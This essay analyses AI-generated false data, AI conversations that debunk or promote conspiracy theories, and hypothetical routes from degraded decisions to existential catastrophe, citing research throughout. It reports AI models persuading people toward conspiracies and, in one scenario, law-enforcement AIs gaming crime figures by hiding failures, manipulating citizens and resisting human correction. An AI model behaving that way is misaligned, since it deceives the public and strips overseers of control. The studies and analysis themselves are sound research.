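The most encouraging evidence for repair comes from conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%, with no sign of fading two months later. Psychologists had previously thought that facts hardly ever change such beliefs. Later experiments tested the method on new events and tried it in reverse.

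| What the AI did | Participants | Average change in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against a theory the person believed (2024) | 2,190 in two experiments | −16.8 and −12.3, compared with a chat about something else |
| The same, with a newer model (2026) | 903, including a group who read a single message | −13.1, compared with a chat about something else |
| Argued against a theory about an event only days old | 472 and 1,042 | −7.0 and −7.5, compared with a chat about something else |
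| Argued against a theory the person was unsure about | 1,092, shared with the row below | −12.1, before to after |
| Argued for a theory the person was unsure about | 1,092, shared with the row above | +13.6, before to after |

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why the conversations work. They detected no difference when the AI announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, halved the length of its answers or treated the exchange as a debate, though the experiment could have missed moderate differences. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A single message tailored to the person's reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers suggest that a human with the same evidence might do just as well.

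Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, when rumours spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within eleven days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events roughly half as much as it did for older theories. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life, but the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

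*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI could promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it could debunk one, and that people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (bottom row of the table). When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its attempts to promote a theory raised belief by 4.6 points instead of roughly 12, and it remained about as good at debunking. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies, while three rivals from other companies usually complied. The advantage of truth therefore depends partly on AI companies' decisions.

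Corrections worked well in the same experiments. After the AI had misled people, a second conversation corrected its false claims and left belief 5.8 points lower than at the start. But participants were corrected immediately and individually, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The participants in all these trials had also agreed to take part for pay. In the 2024 trial the effect was larger among people who trusted institutions more, so the method may work less well on people who have lost that trust, although it had some effect in every group the researchers examined.

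### Claims that are cheap to check

How well any of these repairs works depends on how hard it is to check the claim. Mathematics is close to the ideal case. AI systems now write proofs in languages that a computer can check line by line, and if an AI invented a step, the checking program would reject the proof. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to trust the author and only has to make sure that the theorem means what she thinks it means.

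The invented maize yields are harder to check, but a ministry doesn't have to visit all 500 farms. If the contractor made up every row, a few visits would expose him. If he made up only 25, ten random visits would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and the ministry would need about 60 visits to reduce that chance to 4%. A few spot checks can therefore catch wholesale fabrication but will often miss a small amount of it hidden among real data.

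Some claims can't be checked until someone has relied on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Forecasts of how a rival government will react to a threat are even harder to check, because nobody can repeat the events.

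In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will make repair much easier for the kinds of claim that were already easiest to check, but will help less with questions of judgment. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions.

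Institutions can learn from failures such as the police silence after the Southport murders. When a car hit crowds at a parade in Liverpool in May 2025, Merseyside Police published the suspect's nationality and ethnicity earlier than it might have in the past, according to Gulf Today. We can't tell from one case how much trouble this prevented, but the change took very little effort.

### Losing trust and regaining it

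Correcting a false claim doesn't automatically restore trust in whoever spread it. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a news site is honest. She thinks an honest site gets one story in a hundred wrong, and a dishonest one gets half wrong. A dishonest site is therefore 50 times as likely to get a story wrong, so a single false story lowers her confidence to about 28%. Each true story only doubles the odds that the site is honest, so it takes six to restore her original confidence.

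She is being reasonable, and in this example her trust returns, but only if she keeps reading. If she gives up on the site after the false story, she never sees the six true ones, and she may distrust an honest site for the rest of her life. According to the productivity argument, ignoring a bad source limits the harm, but here it prevents her trust from recovering.

General warnings about misinformation can add to the damage. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable stories for each misleading one, and a warning makes her reject an extra 5% of each kind. The warning then makes her reject 50 reliable stories for every misleading one. Confirming true claims, which current systems hardly ever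 do, would avoid this problem.

In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, 80% of British adults said they were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 48%, or about 38% of all adults, said it had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year. Some news reports wrongly gave the 48% as a share of the whole public. It is difficult for people to judge what caused their own attitudes, and the question covered all misinformation, whether or not it involved AI.

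Surveys that go back further show that most of the decline in trust came before generative AI. According to Gallup, 68% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media in 1972. That had fallen to 34% by autumn 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and to 28% by 2025. In Britain, the share of people who trusted governments to put the country before their party fell from about four in ten in 1986 to fewer than one in five in 2012, according to the British Social Attitudes survey.

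These figures weaken the case against AI, but they don't support the idea that trust soon recovers. According to the Pew Research Center, trust in the US federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to about 20% in the mid-1990s. It rose above 50% after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then fell to about 20% by 2022. A fall of that size can evidently reverse, but this reversal took a national emergency and did not last. Low trust is also not always damage, because people ought to trust a government less if it lies.

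### What would count as irreversible damage

It is reasonable to call the damage irreparable if it would last after the false data stopped and nobody was left with both the means and the freedom to repair it. To be existential in the strict sense, the damage would also have to be worldwide and drastically limit humanity's future.

The loss of records could meet the first part of the test. Even if a ministry measures next year's maize harvest properly, it can't go back and measure last year's. If forgers altered every copy of an old temperature series or the data from a medical trial, the original observations would be permanently lost. That is unlikely for any well-known record, because libraries and archives hold copies that are not connected to each other. It is more plausible for a small data set that exists only on one contractor's server.

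The loss of skills could be permanent. In the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a community whose knowledge falls below a threshold cannot recover on its own. In practice, textbooks and older specialists would make relearning possible but slow.

The most worrying case is one in which people lose the freedom to check data. China corrected its harvest figures after its leaders wanted the truth. Under a world government that never wanted it, false data could last as long as the government did. The false data would help keep the government in power, but it would last because the government could punish anyone who checked it.

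Nobody has yet observed damage from AI-generated false data that meets this test, even within one country. The market hoaxes were over in minutes, evidence can correct many false beliefs, and developers can prevent the worst forms of model collapse by keeping human data. This is good evidence that societies can repair the damage from individual falsehoods, but much weaker evidence that they can repair slow damage. Chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, and a gradual loss of trust or skill could take decades to become obvious.

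Repair can also work and still come too late, as it did for the millions of people who had already starved in China.

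## How degraded decisions could lead to existential catastrophe

Nobody has yet seen AI-generated false data do permanent damage, so any account of how it could lead to an existential catastrophe is hypothetical. Researchers have proposed three main routes. In the direct route, the corruption of information becomes permanent and is itself the catastrophe. In the risk-factor route, bad information makes people fail to deal with another danger, such as a pandemic. In the accumulative route, false data and many other harms weaken society for years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

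### The direct route

Lin (2019), one of the editors of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that corrupted information makes nuclear war and climate change more dangerous, but is also an existential threat in its own right. Lin warned of a "global information dystopia" that would shatter the foundations of democratic government, including truth and logic, and undermine civilisation around the world. To reach an existential catastrophe in the strict sense, the argument needs four premises:

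1. False information spreads until governments and citizens no longer base their decisions on evidence.
2. This happens all over the world.
3. It never ends.
4. A humanity that can't act on evidence has lost most of its potential, even if it survives.

The third premise is the weakest, because acting on falsehoods has consequences. A government that believes inflated harvest reports runs out of grain, and an army that believes its own propaganda loses battles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that cultural beliefs that badly harm a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others, which has limited the damage any ideology could do.

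A world government would be more stable if its rulers knew the truth and lied to everyone else. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ruling party can insist that two and two make five, but its engineers still need them to make four when they design a gun. The party can keep lying partly because its foreign rivals can't conquer it, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

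Even so, a small risk of falling each year adds up over a long time, which makes permanent rule unlikely. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 50% chance of lasting ten thousand years, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.007%.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favour new values among the causes that have destabilised past regimes. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could make it possible to prevent such disruption. For example, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, digital minds would not age, and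 an AGI could apply a constitution indefinitely, as if the US Supreme Court could still ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers it fairly likely that such institutions will be created within our lifetimes.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) points out that a ruling group could also use AI to identify and suppress its opponents. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), moral advances such as the abolition of slavery came through social movements, democratic politics or revolution, and concentrated power backed by AI could resist all three.

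The direct route therefore requires one power to control the world and to have AI capable enough to keep it in control. A government with those advantages could last just as long if it published accurate statistics. False data might help it win power or govern with fewer resources, but wouldn't make its rule permanent.

False data matter more in a scenario that Clarke and Whittlestone base on the work of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Governments hand law enforcement to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls at first, so law enforcement seems to improve. As the systems become more capable, they keep lowering the figure by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. If people took back control, reported crime would rise, so the systems resist. Eventually automated decisions have much more influence over the future than human ones.

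Officials in this story can't correct the false data because the AI that produces it also controls what they see. A survey asking households whether they had been victims of crime would reveal the problem, unless the same AI ran it. The story also depends on the AI having the wrong goal and enough power to stop people from changing it, and such an AI would be dangerous even if it never falsified data.

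### False data as a risk factor

In the risk-factor route, only the final catastrophe has to be permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagram this route with arrows leading from present-day AI, through its effects on power and information, to known sources of existential risk.

Companies design social media recommendation algorithms to hold users' attention, which favours content that makes people angry or confirms what they already think. This makes voters more polarised and easier to mislead, and politicians less willing to compromise, so governments find it harder to pass laws that address any long-term danger. Deepfakes add to the problem by making false stories more convincing and true ones easier to deny.

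Pandemics are the clearest case. Quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if enough people cooperate, and people are less likely to cooperate if they don't trust the authorities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about vaccines that spread during COVID-19. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine a deadlier virus, with various groups spreading falsehoods for their own ends. In that scenario, people would adopt dangerous practices, hospitals would have more patients, and many more people would die.

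Degraded decisions could lead to climate catastrophe in a similar way, but more slowly. Voters and governments have to agree that the danger is real before they will pay to reduce it, and algorithms that promote misleading claims make agreement harder. However, climate disinformation is much older than generative AI.

The path from false data to nuclear war is less clear. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention nuclear war as a danger that the public can influence, but in their diagram the arrow to nuclear weapons comes from rivalry between states, not from social media. AI could intensify that rivalry through an arms race or cyberattacks, but false data would affect it mainly by weakening politics in general. A false warning or a convincing fake during a crisis would link false data to nuclear war more directly.

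Some of these paths matter more than others. Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from climate change. If he is roughly right, a given percentage increase in the pandemic risk matters about 33 times as much as the same percentage increase in the climate risk.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also tentatively suggest that AI's effects on relations between states deserve particular attention, because these effects influence five of the six sources of risk in the diagram. The algorithms at the start of the information path mostly spread what people write, so much of that path would remain even without AI-generated false data.

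### A sum with invented numbers

False data could add to existential risk without directly killing anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a hazard so deadly that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe unless it responds well:

existential risk = P(hazard) × P(response fails)

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of occurring and causes a catastrophe only if the response to it fails. If the response fails 10% of the time, the risk of catastrophe is 1%. If false data degrade decisions so much that the response fails 20% of the time, the risk is 2%. An investigator would attribute all the deaths to the hazard, even though the false data accounted for half of the risk.

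| Effect of false data on decisions | Response fails | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Tiny | 10.1% | 1.01% |
| Moderate | 12% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 20% | 2% |

No one has measured any of these numbers, so we can't tell whether the real effect is closer to the severe row or the tiny one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave numerical estimates to future work and warn that any estimates would be speculative.

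The calculation also counts every failed response as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the chance of a global catastrophe from the chance that humanity then fails to preserve or recover its future. If every failed response led to a global catastrophe, but only one in ten of those catastrophes was unrecoverable, the risk in the severe row would be 0.2% instead of 2%. False data might also hinder recovery. If it raised the chance of permanent failure from 10% to 15%, the risk would be 0.3%. The paper does not estimate these probabilities either.

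### Is everything a risk factor?

Almost anything can be described as a risk factor. For example, a pothole is technically one because it might delay a virologist on her way to the laboratory. Ord called the idea dangerous for this reason, and the same objection applies to the argument about false data as long as nobody knows how much false data raises the risk.

The strongest reason to single out false data is that it can affect many decisions at once, including those about the largest risks. For example, a forged data set could mislead every health agency that uses it. This is a good reason to study false data before problems that affect fewer decisions, but it doesn't show that its effect on existential risk is large.

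Sienicki and Sienicki argue that researchers should examine how information disorder affects coordination and emergency response, and that the quantity of synthetic content is not a sufficient measure of harm. A society may have all the equipment and expertise it needs and still fail because it can't get them to the right place. Safeguards that look separate may also fail together if they rely on the same source of information.

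By this standard, one forged laboratory report could add a lot to the risk if it delays a quarantine by two weeks. If cases double every three days, there will be about 25 times as many when the quarantine begins as there would have been without the delay. Fake videos that delay nobody add nothing to the risk, even if there are a million of them.

Researchers could test whether false data delays decisions by giving some teams of health officials accurate reports of a simulated outbreak, giving other teams the same reports mixed with fabricated ones, and comparing how long each team takes to act. The result would replace one of the invented numbers with a measurement, though it would not be an estimate of existential risk.

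### The accumulative route

Kasirzadeh starts from harms that researchers usually class as social, such as manipulation and surveillance. In a decisive catastrophe, a single cause, such as an AI far more capable than people, overwhelms the world quickly. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions interact and make society less resilient until a "triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The argument has four steps:

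1. AI causes many harms that society could survive individually.
2. These harms make each other worse, because economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another.
3. Society becomes less able to correct itself, and eventually crosses a threshold.
4. A shock then causes a worldwide collapse from which nobody can recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into household devices, and deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible.

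Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, while governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response.

In this story, false data lead people to distrust one another and the authorities before the blackout, and that distrust then hampers efforts to restore order. The power would still go out without the false data, but the recovery might go better.

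Grey and Segerie describe how such damage could build up without anyone intending it. A newspaper uses AI to cut costs, a platform filters for whatever looks trustworthy, and a research institute uses AI to publish faster. Each decision makes sense on its own, but eventually verifying a claim takes more time or money than most people will spend. Grey and Segerie think the result could perhaps be catastrophic. However, they use that word for disasters from which humanity can recover, including the failure of democracies because of AI disinformation.

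### Thresholds and recovery

Accumulated damage could be dangerous even if it levels off, because smaller shocks could then cause a collapse. Suppose shocks large enough to collapse a healthy society happen once in a thousand years on average, while shocks large enough to collapse a weakened one happen once in a hundred. The weakened society would have about a 63% chance of collapsing within a century, compared with about 10% for the healthy one, even though the two would look much the same in most years.

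Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to find the real thresholds. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any amount of damage short of collapse is consistent with it. One objection is that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for early warning signs and run simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but until someone carries it out, the 2040 story, like the imagined run on Britain's banks, shows only that the sequence is conceivable, not how likely it is.

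The final step, from collapse to permanent collapse, has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world economy recovered from the COVID-19 disruption quickly enough to be larger in 2021 than in 2019. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis by Luisa Rodriguez to support the view that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

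The accumulative route therefore requires several other serious harms, a shock large enough to set off the collapse, and something that prevents recovery. The 2040 story includes the first two but nothing that would prevent recovery.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kasirzadeh's treat people as onlookers and include feedback that reinforces the risks but none that would slow them down. But people organise against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Countries also differ in how they control AI. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and what people say about it.

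This is a serious problem for a hypothesis that requires a worldwide collapse. If countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, they are less likely to cross a threshold at the same time, and those that don't cross it can help the rest. Jedlička overstates the case slightly, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. But nobody in the 2040 story resists successfully.

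Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe. Resistance can fail, as the Luddites' did, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives. People also have to agree roughly on what is wrong before they can act together to stop it, so false data that prevent this agreement would weaken the resistance Jedlička is counting on.

### Does a catastrophe need a decisive moment?

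Ord's view of existential catastrophe seems to rule out the accumulative route. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord describes such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the accumulative route also ends with a triggering event. Ord could call that event the decisive moment and treat everything before it as risk factors. The 2040 story would then fit the same formula as the pandemic, with the cyberattack as the hazard and years of accumulated damage raising the chance that the response fails. Kasirzadeh also notes that Ord has described climate change as a gradual process made up of many people's small choices.

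Whether we see a catastrophe as a decisive event or as accumulated damage still affects how we try to prevent it. Both views give reason to protect power grids from attack, but someone who takes accumulation seriously would also protect the courts and statistical offices that people will need after the power fails.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that may have no triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because these systems depend on people's work and participation. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

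If AI can do nearly all human work better or more cheaply, governments and companies lose a reason to serve people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has little need to listen to voters. Those companies can spend their growing wealth on persuading politicians and the public to accept more automation. Firms that keep human workers lose out to firms that don't. People gradually lose their influence over how society uses its resources. In the extreme case, they can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be worldwide and permanent.

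False data play only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues mention deepfakes and propaganda bots as new dangers that societies will need time to learn to resist. They also worry that AI could spread harmful ideologies that no longer depend on human followers, which would remove the limit on how much damage such beliefs can do. But their main argument would still hold if every statistic were accurate, and the economy might even look healthy by the usual measures.

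Gradual disempowerment is therefore an argument about AI in general, much like the model in which accurate AI advice discourages people from learning. False data could make it harder for people to notice it and organise against it. But accurate data would not be enough to stop it, because a company that understood the danger perfectly would still face competitors that used AI. The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every role and on institutions allowing it.

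Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term to their sum for a permanent loss of human influence that happens without any prior catastrophe. Information has a clearer role in the rest of their analysis, where it affects whether people can contain a crisis in time. If they are right, false data are most dangerous when people have to act together quickly, and matter less in a slow transfer of power that would happen anyway.

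### Earlier societies had worse information

Another objection to all these routes is that humanity has survived with far worse information than it has now. In 1348 the medical faculty of the University of Paris blamed the Black Death on a conjunction of planets. Most people couldn't read, and rulers often had only a vague idea of how many subjects they had.

A medieval king could ruin his own country with a foolish decision, but earlier societies had no means of endangering people on every continent. Governments have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, so most of human history is poor evidence about the danger of combining bad information with such weapons.

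Eighty years without an all-out nuclear war is also only weak evidence. The chance of getting through that period without one would have been 45% if the risk were 1% a year and 92% if it were 0.1% a year, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

One could object that governments now have much better information than they did in 1962, when the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 couldn't find out whether war had begun. A moderate decline would leave them no worse informed than people who survived the Cold War. This is a good point about nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring about engineered pathogens, because Cold War governments didn't have today's tools for designing them.

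Modern societies also depend more on information from far away. A medieval villager could see how much grain was in the barn, while people in a modern city rely on reports from suppliers and officials that few of them could check. Even in China's famine, the villagers knew the harvest was poor, but the people who set the grain quotas did not know how poor it was.

### AI could also improve decisions

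AI may improve people's decisions more than its false data worsens them. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that researchers have already used machine learning to predict how Zika and COVID-19 would spread. They suggest that AI could also help countries cooperate, for example by making it easier to verify that biology laboratories are working safely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help humanity deal with existential risks, but they deliberately do not assess whether its overall effect is good or bad.

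Suppose false data raise the chance of a failed response from 10% to 12%, but AI also improves forecasts and speeds up research, which cuts that chance by a third, to 8%. If the chance of the hazard is still 10%, existential risk falls from 1% to 0.8%, so humanity is safer with AI than without it.

The false data would still be a risk factor. Without them, the same benefits would reduce the chance of failure from 10% to about 6.7%, and the risk to 0.67%. Ord's measure isolates a single factor, so a separate benefit doesn't cancel it out. The objection is a good reason to keep using AI despite the false data it produces, but not a reason to tolerate those data.

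The benefits may also be smallest in the situations that matter most. A system that has learned from ordinary outbreaks might do badly on an engineered virus that spreads in an unfamiliar way. If health agencies everywhere used the same system, they would all make the same mistake. Forged case reports in the data would also make its forecasts less reliable.
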